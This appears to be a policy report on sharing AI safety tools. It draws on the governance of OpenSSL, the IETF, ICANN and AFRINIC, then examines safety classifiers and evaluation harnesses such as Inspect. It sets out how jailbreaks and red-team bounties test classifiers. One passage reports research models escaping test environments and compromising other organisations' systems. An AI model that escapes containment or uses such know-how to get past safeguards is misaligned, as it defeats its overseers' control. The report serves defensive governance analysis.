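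The bug is weaker evidence for the theory. The programmer who introduced it had co-written the heartbeat specification, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code. Marquess also pointed out that large companies and governments used OpenSSL for two years without reporting the flaw. Google, which eventually found it, had always had plenty of money. OpenSSL lacked people whose job was to keep looking for mistakes in old code, and the defence agencies' spending on certification didn't provide them.

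Careful review also misses flaws. The OpenSSL team had far more money and stricter rules than in 2014, but it still missed the flaws that AISLE found. In September 2026, OpenSSL fixed another serious flaw that could leak memory, according to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026).

Money therefore looks necessary for upkeep, but its effect depends on what it buys and on the project's rules. The funders of a shared safety tool could set aside part of the budget for review and repair, and ensure no single funder can close the project. Its steward could require a second person to approve and rebuild every release. These measures would suit an open test library such as Inspect Evals, which has already had to appeal for funding.

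Companies can fund shared software without jointly owning the code. Eighteen companies, many of them competitors, helped pay for OpenSSL's upkeep without getting a vote on what went into the code, though they did want a say in how the fund spent their money. Developers who pay for a shared safety tool would also need a say in the spending, or the largest donor could decide which tests get funded.

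## Internet governance bodies and the control of shared resources

Internet governance means making the rules and decisions that let separate networks work as one internet. Rival companies and hostile states all depend on three of the organisations involved, which divide control differently. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), in which anyone may take part, writes technical standards, including TLS, the protocol that OpenSSL implements. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, coordinates the domain names and numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency in which governments make the decisions.

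### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF can't take binding votes because it has no members, and so no defined set of voters. Governments have no formal role in it. Participants follow the motto "rough consensus and running code", from a 1992 talk by the engineer David Clark. Running code means software that already works.

Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, sets out how a proposal becomes a standard:

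1. Its authors post a draft online for at least two weeks, and anyone may comment.
2. A working group, which anyone may join, recommends the draft to a committee of senior engineers, the Internet Engineering Steering Group.
3. The steering group announces a last call and takes comments from the public for at least two more weeks.
4. The steering group approves or rejects the draft.
5. To reach the highest rank, the standard also needs at least two independent implementations that work with each other, and a record of successful use.

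Anyone who thinks an IETF working group has ignored an objection or made a technical mistake can appeal, first to the group's chair and eventually to the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body. The IETF is updating these rules, and its *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* (2026) lists a replacement that reached working group last call in July.

In the IETF, the chair of a working group decides when it has reached consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) advises chairs to look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. If 100 people support a protocol, a few object that it will congest the network, and nobody answers the objection, the group has no consensus. In the opposite example, an engineer whose favourite algorithm has lost the argument recruits 100 people to demand it, mostly colleagues who have never taken part in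 the group. If they offer no new technical information when the chair asks for it, the chair may declare consensus despite their objections.

At meetings, a chair sometimes asks each side to hum. The volume suggests where to start the discussion, and people are less likely to mistake a hum for a vote than they are a show of hands. Resnick also rejects deals in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because both faults would stay in the standard. He concedes that many groups had begun to decide by majority anyway.

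This method suits disagreements that evidence can settle, such as what a test harness should record in its logs. It would work badly for setting the policy of a shared classifier. If two governments disagree about which political messages to block, no technical answer will satisfy both, and the chair would be choosing between them.

### How companies gain influence

Companies can't send delegates to the IETF, but they can pay employees to take part as individuals, even full time. The most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of the drafts between 2010 and 2019, according to an analysis cited in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). Critics also say that a confrontational style keeps nonprofits away.

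Participation is also concentrated at the W3C, which writes standards for web pages and charges for membership. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found that Google had placed far more people in W3C groups than any other organisation. The W3C's chartered groups scored 0.68 on the Gini index and its other groups 0.44, where 0 means that every organisation has the same number of people and 1 means that one organisation has them all. The membership fee is one plausible reason. These figures may not reflect influence, since a group's chair or the editor of its text can matter more than several ordinary participants.

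The IETF limits company control mainly through how it chooses its leaders. Each year it randomly draws ten volunteers from people who have taken part recently, with no more than two from the same employer, to form a committee that chooses people for the senior posts. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader, and a second randomly drawn committee can then do so by a three-quarters vote. A company can't buy a committee seat, though it can improve its chances of getting one by sending more people to take part.

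AI companies have made a different arrangement for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets AI agents use outside tools. Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each appoint one member of the foundation's governing board, and the charter caps their number at eight. The next tier of members shares one seat, and the remaining tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block can each veto changes to the charter.

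Rivals therefore own the foundation jointly, but they don't fully control its main project, MCP. Two lead maintainers hold final authority over it for life, and its contributors can't remove them. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond point out that the maintainers could favour their employers' products or refuse a security feature their employers disliked. The researchers don't claim that anyone has abused this power. A shared safety tool with the same rules would work well enough for its eight owners, but a ninth developer or a government would have to accept the tool as it was.

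### The ITU and New IP

Governments make the final decisions in the ITU, but companies can join and submit proposals. In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese mobile operators and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU begin work on "New IP", a redesign of the protocols that carry data across the internet. Huawei argued that networks were splitting into separate systems that needed translators between them, and that future uses, such as holographic calls, would need faster and more predictable connections. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF, quotes the proposal's aim of a "top-down design for the future network" (Internet Society, 2020).

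The IETF sent the ITU a formal response to Huawei's New IP proposal in March 2020. The IETF called the proposal harmful and its premises factually wrong, according to TechSpot's *Huawei's proposal to replace TCP/IP is going nowhere fast*. ETNO, which represented European telecoms operators, said that nobody had yet shown a need for New IP and that the ITU would duplicate the IETF's work. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, used its ITU membership to object, as its employee Hogewoning explained. Some critics also feared that the design's tracking and authentication features would help governments control their citizens. Huawei's backers renamed the proposal in July 2020, but the ITU never adopted it.

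Some of the objectors were defending their own position, so their opposition alone doesn't prove that the design was bad. An earlier contest gives better evidence about standards that governments sponsor. In the 1980s one of the ITU's committees and the International Organization for Standardization developed OSI, a rival to the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP. European governments, IBM and at one point the US government backed OSI. Its committees tried to complete the specifications before anyone had working software, and added features to satisfy every delegation until engineers struggled to build compatible products. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond write that by the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were organising their work by email sent over TCP/IP.

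### Names, numbers and the American contract

When a browser looks up a web address, the search starts from the root zone, a file that lists who runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .ru. The IANA functions are maintaining this file, handing out blocks of numerical addresses, and recording the code numbers that protocols use. Until 2016 ICANN performed them under a contract with the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department.

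ICANN decided on changes to the root zone, the US government's NTIA approved them, and the American company Verisign edited the file. The NTIA never refused a change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. But its power to refuse, which no other government had, reassured users that someone could step in if ICANN went bankrupt or fell under one group's control.

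In 2014 the NTIA announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took it over. Opponents in Congress feared that hostile states would gain influence, and Congress barred the agency from spending money on the handover for two budget years. The contract expired on October 1, 2016, and the NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship of the IANA Functions* (2016) records that from October 20 Verisign no longer needed the agency's approval.

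Several arrangements replaced American oversight. A new ICANN subsidiary performs the IANA functions for domain names under a contract with its parent, and Verisign still edits the root zone file, now under a contract with ICANN. The regional address registries and the IETF each have their own agreement that they can hold ICANN to, covering the numbers they use. The ICANN board answers to the Empowered Community, five groups that represent address registries, managers of country domains, the generic-domain industry and its users, ordinary internet users, and governments.

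The Empowered Community can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and dismiss its directors. According to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry, a decision needs at least three groups in favour and no more than one against, so no single group can force a decision through or stop one. Governments can also give the board formal advice when they all agree, and the board needs a 60% vote to reject it.

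ICANN comes close to joint ownership because its users' groups can together replace the board. However, most of their powers only let them react to the board's actions, and ICANN remains subject to Californian law and American sanctions.

### Ukraine's request

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking its domains (.ru, .рф and .su), arranging the revocation of web certificates issued for sites in them, and shutting down the root servers in Russia. Removing .ru from the root zone would gradually have stopped computers around the world from finding any site with that ending, whether it belonged to the Kremlin, a hospital or a critic of the war.

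On March 2, 2022, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russian internet domains and revoke their certificates, mainly on procedural grounds. For country domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and the agreed policies don't let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative, as InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) reports. Marby also wrote that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority" and that its founders built it to keep the internet working, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. ICANN couldn't have revoked the certificates because independent companies issue them. RIPE NCC, which Ukraine had asked to withdraw Russian addresses, also said it would stay neutral.

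This was a hard test because sympathy for Ukraine was widespread. On the day of Marby's refusal, 141 countries voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and an order from an American court or the US Treasury would have been harder to refuse. ICANN won one partial test of that kind in 2016, when a US appeals court stopped people with court judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea from seizing those countries' domains. The court ruled this way largely because seizure would have harmed others who relied on the domain name system.

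ICANN could refuse convincingly because its rules already specified whose requests it acts on. The steward of a shared list of trusted AI developers or signing keys might face similar demands in a crisis. It would need the power to remove a stolen key within hours, so it couldn't promise never to remove anyone. Its owners would have to agree beforehand which technical grounds justify removal, and who can overrule the steward if it acts on political ones.

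### The crisis at AFRINIC

AFRINIC, based in Mauritius, is one of five regional registries that distribute internet addresses, and it serves 54 nations across Africa and the Indian Ocean. There are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses under the older IPv4 system, so large blocks are valuable. AFRINIC tried to take back a large block from a member company, Cloud Innovation, which it accused of misusing the addresses. The company sued, maintaining that it had acquired them legitimately.

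According to Briefly's *AFRINIC has elected a board. Now the hard work begins*, the lawsuits left the registry unable to appoint a chief executive, elect a board or allocate addresses. A Mauritian court put a receiver in charge and told him to hold elections. *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025), by South Africa's association of internet providers, ISPA, says that the head of the nominations committee suspended voting in the first election, in June 2025, after reports of irregularities. Several parties complained of fraud to the police, and the receiver annulled the election two days after the suspension.

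In July, Lindqvist (2025), Marby's successor at ICANN, warned AFRINIC's members against signing powers of attorney that would let someone else make decisions for them. ICANN couldn't find out what condition AFRINIC's records and backups were in, according to CircleID's *ICANN Warns of Governance Crisis at AFRINIC Amid Allegations and Legal Challenges* (2025). Meanwhile, Cloud Innovation was trying to have the registry dissolved.

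A second election produced a board of eight, seven of whom Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had endorsed. The dispute was still going on in May 2026, when Dayekh (2026), a critic, wrote to ICANN questioning its neutrality and its dealings with Smart Africa. A review of AFRINIC's bylaws was also still under way.

AFRINIC was vulnerable because one member had a great deal to lose from a single decision and could fight it in court for years. Members' right to elect the board didn't protect the registry. Addresses already in use kept working, but African networks that needed new ones had no other regional registry to apply to. A steward of shared safety records could reduce this risk by depositing up-to-date copies with a second organisation that has clear authority to take over.

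### Standards and registries

Bradner describes the internet as relying on "voluntary adherence" to its protocols, so anyone may ignore a standard. Two standards for the same job can also coexist if engineers build translators between them. A registry, however, gives each name or number to at most one holder. If two registries assigned .ru to different organisations, the same web address could lead to different sites depending on which list a computer used, and nobody could rely on either list.

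A registry can divide its work among several organizations. ICANN gives each regional registry separate blocks of addresses, and each hands out only its own, so two registries can't assign the same address. Only the authority that divides the blocks has to be a single body. Governments can also run such an authority, as they do through the ITU for international telephone codes.

Some identifiers need no registry at all. Anyone can compute a 256-bit cryptographic fingerprint from a file, and the chance that any two of *n* different files share one by accident is about

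*n*² / 2²⁵⁷

The probability that any two of a trillion files share a 256-bit fingerprint by chance is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴. Two institutes can therefore use a fingerprint to refer to the same version of a model without asking anyone to assign it a number.

Someone who loses an argument over a standard can leave and still have a working system, though it will be less compatible with others. A country that leaves a registry can copy the list, but it can't make others use its copy. Votes, appeals and limits on the steward therefore matter more in a registry than in a standards body.

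| Part of a safety tool | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log format of an evaluation harness | Standard | Institutes can convert logs from one format to another |
| Format of an attestation statement | Standard | A program can read several formats |
| Identifiers for AI incidents | Registry | Duplicate numbers would make people miscount incidents |
| List of trusted signing keys | Between the two | Each verifier can keep its own list, but a statement is useful only to those whose lists include its key |
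| Held-out test questions | Neither | Several secret sets can coexist |
| Classifier or interpretability library | Neither | Each developer can run a different one |

Most safety tools are not registries, so rivals could start with voluntary standards and remain free to leave. The case for shared control is strongest for the few lists that lose their purpose if they split. Evaluation suites are an awkward exception, because a rival that leaves a common test gives up comparable scores.

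### Did American power come first?

A sceptic could say that these institutions worked because the United States had already built the internet. The Defense Department paid for the early network, American researchers set its technical conventions, and other countries joined a system that was already running. The US government gave up its contract only once alternatives had become impractical, and it ruled out an intergovernmental successor. On this reading, rivals accepted an American arrangement because staying out would have left them worse off, and they never agreed to share control of the internet.

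The history supports much of this. But American power doesn't explain why TCP/IP beat OSI, which the US government also backed for a time. TCP/IP won partly because it had working software and a growing number of users. American power also doesn't fully explain why Russia and China have stayed in the common system since 2016. One reason is surely what they would lose by leaving. Another may be that ICANN has given them little cause to leave. For example, it refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's top-level domains.

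In December 2025, the United Nations reviewed 20 years of internet governance, which gave states a chance to demand something different. Developing countries complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made the decisions that affected them, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a nonprofit that followed the negotiations. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) nevertheless says that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. The document also made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting, a permanent UN body and asked it to work on an intergovernmental dialogue open to other participants. No country asked for a vote, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope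 in a Darkening Political Landscape*. The agreement committed governments to very little because the forum doesn't control standards, names or addresses.

No country has an AI safety tool so widely used that its rivals must join it, as they had to join the early internet. Among test harnesses, Inspect comes closest, but a Chinese institute that dislikes its rules can still build another at modest cost. Rivals would not have to join a new registry of AI incidents either. Its founders would need to agree on voting, removal and succession before it had enough users to make leaving difficult.

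## Safety classifiers

Each developer can run its own safety classifier, so developers have little reason to share one unless it is better or cheaper. OpenAI has published classifiers for anyone to use, while Anthropic has not released its strongest ones. Both decisions may be right, because the companies built these classifiers to detect different harms.

### From a written policy to a threshold

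Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic makes the classifiers that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. Staff write a policy in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
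2. A model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around safeguards.
4. Engineers train a language model on the labelled examples until it can score how likely a text is to be harmful.
5. They choose a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it.

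Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's engineers first set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests.

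| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 5 | 989,901 |

Anyone reviewing the blocked requests would read about 105 harmless ones for every harmful one. In general, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

*r*·*c* / (*r*·*c* + (1 − *r*)·*f*)

where *r* is the fraction of requests that are harmful, *c* is the fraction of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Here the share is 0.9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.05% would raise it to 16%. If harmful requests were ten times as common and *f* stayed at 1%, it would be about 9%. Two companies that run the same classifier may therefore need different thresholds.

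### Policies learned in training and policies read at run time

OpenAI points out that changing a rule in a traditional classifier means collecting new examples and retraining it. Users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models only have to edit the written policy. A gaming forum could add a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a shopping site could add one about fake reviews.

This flexibility takes time and computing power, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on a subject such as biology, then uses the slower Safety Reasoner to check that content against a detailed policy.

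OpenAI's technical report on the two open models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), compares them with Safety Reasoner. In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger open model was right 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. This scoring understates how often the models are right about a single policy. With five policies, for example, a model that was right about each one 86% of the time would be right about all five only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. On ToxicChat, a public test of single judgements, the open models scored 79–80% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Safety Reasoner scored 81.3%.

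By the summer of 2026, most new open classifiers could take a policy as input, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image and is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Accuracy still varies widely between tests. The mid-sized version of a similar model, described in *AdaGuard* (2026), was right 89% of the time on one benchmark and 72% on another.

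Ponak also explains that these scores can mislead because the judgement a model learned in training may happen to match the benchmark's policy. The model may then make mistakes when a user supplies a different policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning gpt-oss-safeguard prints can include rules that aren't in the supplied policy, so that reasoning isn't conclusive evidence that the model followed the policy.

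### The dispute over open weights

gpt-oss-safeguard is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits commercial use. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST welcomes the fact that nobody can withdraw the release. This also means that if someone finds a serious weakness, OpenAI can publish a better version but can't recall the old one.

*OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, collected reactions to the release. David Krueger, a professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, said it would help attackers find ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Some prompts that attackers find by practising on a private copy may also fool closed models. Other experts feared that businesses would feel safer than they were. In response, OpenAI referred Fortune to its announcement and technical report, neither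 of which discusses attackers who practise on the weights.

The one relevant result in the technical report comes from OpenAI's test of whether a user's message could make the models disobey a prior instruction. The larger model resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the model OpenAI built it from, and the smaller one resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64%. This is only indirect evidence about classification, because OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against.

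Two researchers defended the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of Oxford argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway, so developers might as well have tools that stop the less determined. He mentioned a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. His argument is persuasive for spam or insults, where stopping most offenders prevents most of the harm, but weaker for biological weapons, where a single determined attacker could do enormous damage.

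OpenAI also withheld the parts that would help attackers most. It didn't release Safety Reasoner, and it says the teen-safety policies it published in 2026 don't include everything in its internal ones. An attacker who practises on gpt-oss-safeguard is therefore using a model that is similar to OpenAI's own defences but not identical. However, Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* points out that outsiders still can't see where OpenAI sets the limits in its products.

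### ROOST as a steward

ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release, is the closest thing to a shared home for open classifiers. It launched in Paris in February 2025. In *Launching ROOST*, the organization's president, François, put its initial funding at $28 million. The founding partners were Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several philanthropies, including the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

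Discord had learned the danger of depending on someone else's safety service in 2018, when Twitter bought Smyte, a company Discord used to scan content for abuse. Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025). Discord then had to build its own system. An open licence would have let it keep running the software it already had.

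Rival companies pay for ROOST but don't own it jointly. François writes that it is "not a corporate membership organization". ROOST's *Who we are* lists a board co-chaired by Discord's chief legal officer and a director from the Hewlett Foundation. Its members include people from Google and Mozilla. The board appoints a committee that guides technical work. ROOST has final control of the official code, and its governance rules describe users' freedom to make their own copy as the check on that control.

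ROOST released several tools in 2026. Osprey detects and investigates abuse, and ROOST says it was already handling more than 50 million events a day at platforms such as Bluesky. Coop, whose first full version came out in June, sends flagged content to human reviewers and carries out their decisions. One company with tens of millions of users estimated that Coop had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. ROOST also lists open models from Mila, Mistral, Roblox and others, and collects well-written policies that anyone can load into these models.

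ROOST supplies the tools and lets each platform write its own rules, so companies with different rules can support it more easily. Most of its work concerns content moderation and child safety. It offers no evidence about whether companies should pool classifiers for weapons.

### Anthropic's private classifiers

Anthropic has published its method for making weapons classifiers but not their weights, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security. They report that Anthropic tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions. Anthropic told them how the system was designed, much as Kerckhoffs would have advised, but did not give them the weights. No participant reported a jailbreak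 that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model alone and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

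*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which works in two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads the activations that Claude computes anyway while writing an answer. It takes almost no extra compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores.

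| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious flaws found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing costs is large and easy to measure, but the security gain is less certain because testers found so few flaws. They found one in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three to four expected at the first generation's rate, so the difference could partly be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. These results weaken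 Trager's claim that determined attackers will succeed anyway, since delaying them this long is valuable.

This probe works only on the activations of the model Anthropic trained it for, so rivals such as OpenAI or Google couldn't use it even if Anthropic offered it. They would have to train their own, which they can do from the published method. Despite Anthropic's secrecy, UK AISI, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI have all tested versions of the system by attacking them.

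### Classifiers from China and disagreement about harm

Chinese developers also publish classifiers. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in three sizes, for 119 languages and dialects, under the same licence as OpenAI's models. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compared classifiers across multiple languages. The largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 87.1 in its more lenient mode, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 averaged 63.3. A Chinese company that wants a moderation model therefore gains little from an American one.

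Differences in policy may explain part of that gap. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) observes that the makers of classifiers and test sets often follow conflicting policies. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases between safe and unsafe, which the operator treats as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on a test set called Aegis, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat. Neither mode matched the labels best on both sets.

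The Qwen team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, and applied the "controversial" label where their answers conflicted. The label therefore marks borderline cases under the team's own policy and doesn't resolve disputes between governments. A text that Beijing considers plainly harmful and Washington considers plainly lawful might not be borderline under either government's rules.

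Political speech is the hardest case. One of Qwen3Guard's categories, "Politically Sensitive Topics", covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public. Many Western platforms have had similar rules against misinformation. Enforcing these rules requires someone to decide which claims are false, and a Chinese regulator and an American historian would disagree about what happened in Beijing in June 1989.

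A classifier that reads a policy would let each side use the same weights with its own rules. This has two drawbacks. First, the judgement the model learned in training may still affect its answers, which would favour the side that trained it. Second, an American company that helped improve the weights would also be improving a tool for Chinese censorship. Publishing a model has the same effect, but joint owners would share responsibility for the model and might face a vote on making it better at political work.

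Agreeing on what to block is easier for biological weapons, because the United States and China have both joined the treaty that bans them. They could still disagree about how much legitimate research to block, and someone could learn from a very detailed policy what matters in making a weapon. General categories like those in Anthropic's constitution avoid most of that danger. Rivals could agree on a minimum list of what to forbid, and each could add to it.

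A common policy would also spare developers from exchanging dangerous material. Anthropic's method turns a written policy into training examples, so each developer could produce its own in private. The Qwen team used a similar technique, getting unsafe answers from models that had not yet received safety training.

### Which parts to share

The training code is the easiest part to publish, since anyone can read and fix it. Public scrutiny of the software that runs a classifier would also help. In Anthropic's first test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier was triggered.

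The policy text on weapons is the best candidate for joint ownership. Developers and states that rely on a shared minimum standard will want a say in changing it, and they will be reluctant to adopt a definition that one rival can rewrite alone. Policies on political speech should stay separate.

Whether **weights** should be a jointly owned public good depends on the harm the classifier detects. Companies already supply general moderation models free, often because they need them anyway. Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its training data and moderate its own assistant. A private copy of a weapons classifier would be far more useful to an attacker. If attackers could practise on a common classifier, it would no longer provide the benefit calculated earlier, a lower chance that at least one developer lets an attack through. Smaller developers that can't build their own classifier could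 pay to use a larger company's as a service, though they could lose access, as Smyte's customers did.

Each operator should set its own thresholds, because the right ones depend on its traffic. Operators could still publish their rates of missed harms and false alarms on a common test.

**Examples of dangerous content** are the riskiest part to release. *RePolicy* (2026) published a classifier for AI agents in full, including its training data, and warned that the data could reveal failure patterns useful to attackers. Publishing data on agents' ordinary mistakes may be acceptable, but publishing data on weapons would be reckless. Developers that trust one another could still exchange new jailbreaks in a closed group, with the dangerous answers removed.

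| Part | Gain from common use | Supplied anyway? | Harm from disclosure | Can all parties check it? | Cost if it fails everywhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Saves work | Mostly | Low | Yes | Moderate, but quick to fix | Open licence, separate owners |
| Policy on weapons | High | Partly | Low if general | Yes | Moderate | Joint ownership |
| Policy on political speech | Low | Yes | Low | Yes | High, if one view prevails | Separate |
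| Weights for general moderation | Moderate | Yes | Moderate | Partly | Moderate | Open licence, separate owners |
| Weights for weapons | Moderate | By the largest developers | High | Partly, through supervised tests | High | Private, with outside testing |
| Thresholds | Low | Yes | Moderate | Yes, through error rates | Moderate | Private |
| Dangerous examples | Moderate | Partly | High | Only by those admitted | Low | Private, with a closed group for jailbreaks |

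## Evaluation suites

The harness, test items, elicitation methods and scores of an evaluation suite can each have a different owner. Elicitation methods are ways to get a model's best performance, such as giving it tools, a memory or more attempts. Scores from a common suite are comparable, but its test items measure less as more people see them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "harness" more broadly, for the prompts, tools and memory that surround a model during a test. Those components belong with elicitation because they change how well the model performs. In practice, one program often handles both jobs.

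### Inspect

UK AISI's harness, Inspect, has three main components:

- A dataset is a table of test items. One column holds the question or task, and the other holds the right answer or instructions for marking.
- A solver is a chain of steps that gets an answer out of the model. The simplest one sends the question and collects the reply. Others let the model criticise its own reply, or use tools over many steps.
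- A scorer compares the result with the right answer, either by matching text or by asking another model to judge.

A tester can replace any of these without changing the others. To run a test on Google's model instead of OpenAI's, the tester changes a few words in a command.

Although the British government owns Inspect, much of the expertise is now outside government. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that also maintains Petri. Apollo Research switched to Inspect after a three-month trial because it had features, such as secure spaces for running agents, that Apollo would have needed months to build. The testing nonprofit METR has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it, according to UK AISI. When METR moved from its old framework, it retested models under the new one, because changing the software can by itself change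 scores.

UK AISI launched the companion library, Inspect Evals, with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left mistakes unnoticed. The library now has more than 200 tests.

A harness is only part of what a testing institute needs. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, which it published in 2026 with code where it could, describes five layers:

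1. **Evaluate** is the test framework, Inspect.
2. **Isolate** keeps the model's actions contained, with stronger barriers for more dangerous work.
3. **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the institute can audit the calls and limit spending.
4. **Run** gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
5. **Scale** hosts the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

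Copying the first layer costs almost nothing, while the last two need hardware and staff. An open licence therefore helps a rich institute more than a poor one.

Isolating models during tests has become urgent. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which research models got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. OpenAI has since promised to review how outside testers isolate and monitor high-risk cyber tests, and to bring together government institutes, evaluators and rival developers to improve shared practice. Public scrutiny would help improve isolation software, as it does other security code. But if every institute used the same software, a model that escaped from one could escape from all of them.

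### Moonshot and AILuminate

Singapore's Moonshot, released in 2024, does much the same job as Inspect. It pairs each dataset with a scoring method in a "recipe" and groups recipes into "cookbooks". It also has an interface for attacking a model by hand. Moonshot belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit. A Singaporean government agency owns the foundation, but companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft are senior members and help set its direction.

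AILuminate is mainly a set of about 24,000 prompts used to grade how often chatbots give unsafe answers in 12 categories, including violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities, wrote the prompts and launched AILuminate in December 2024. Half the prompts are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. Grades run from Poor to Excellent. A chatbot rated Good gives unsafe answers roughly as often as a reference system made from other models.

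| | Inspect | Moonshot | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The British government | A foundation owned by Singapore's government | An industry and academic consortium |
| Who decides on changes | UK AISI | The foundation, advised by member companies | MLCommons and its working groups |
| Test items | Public library, plus the user's own | Public library, plus the user's own | Practice prompts and hidden prompts |
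| Main product | Software | Software | A grade |

The AILuminate benchmark comes closest to joint ownership by rivals. Engineers from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel helped develop it, and a consortium can share the cost of writing questions. But some of these companies also make the models it grades, and hiding the prompts doesn't stop them from favouring a test that is too easy for all their models.

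### How questions lose their value

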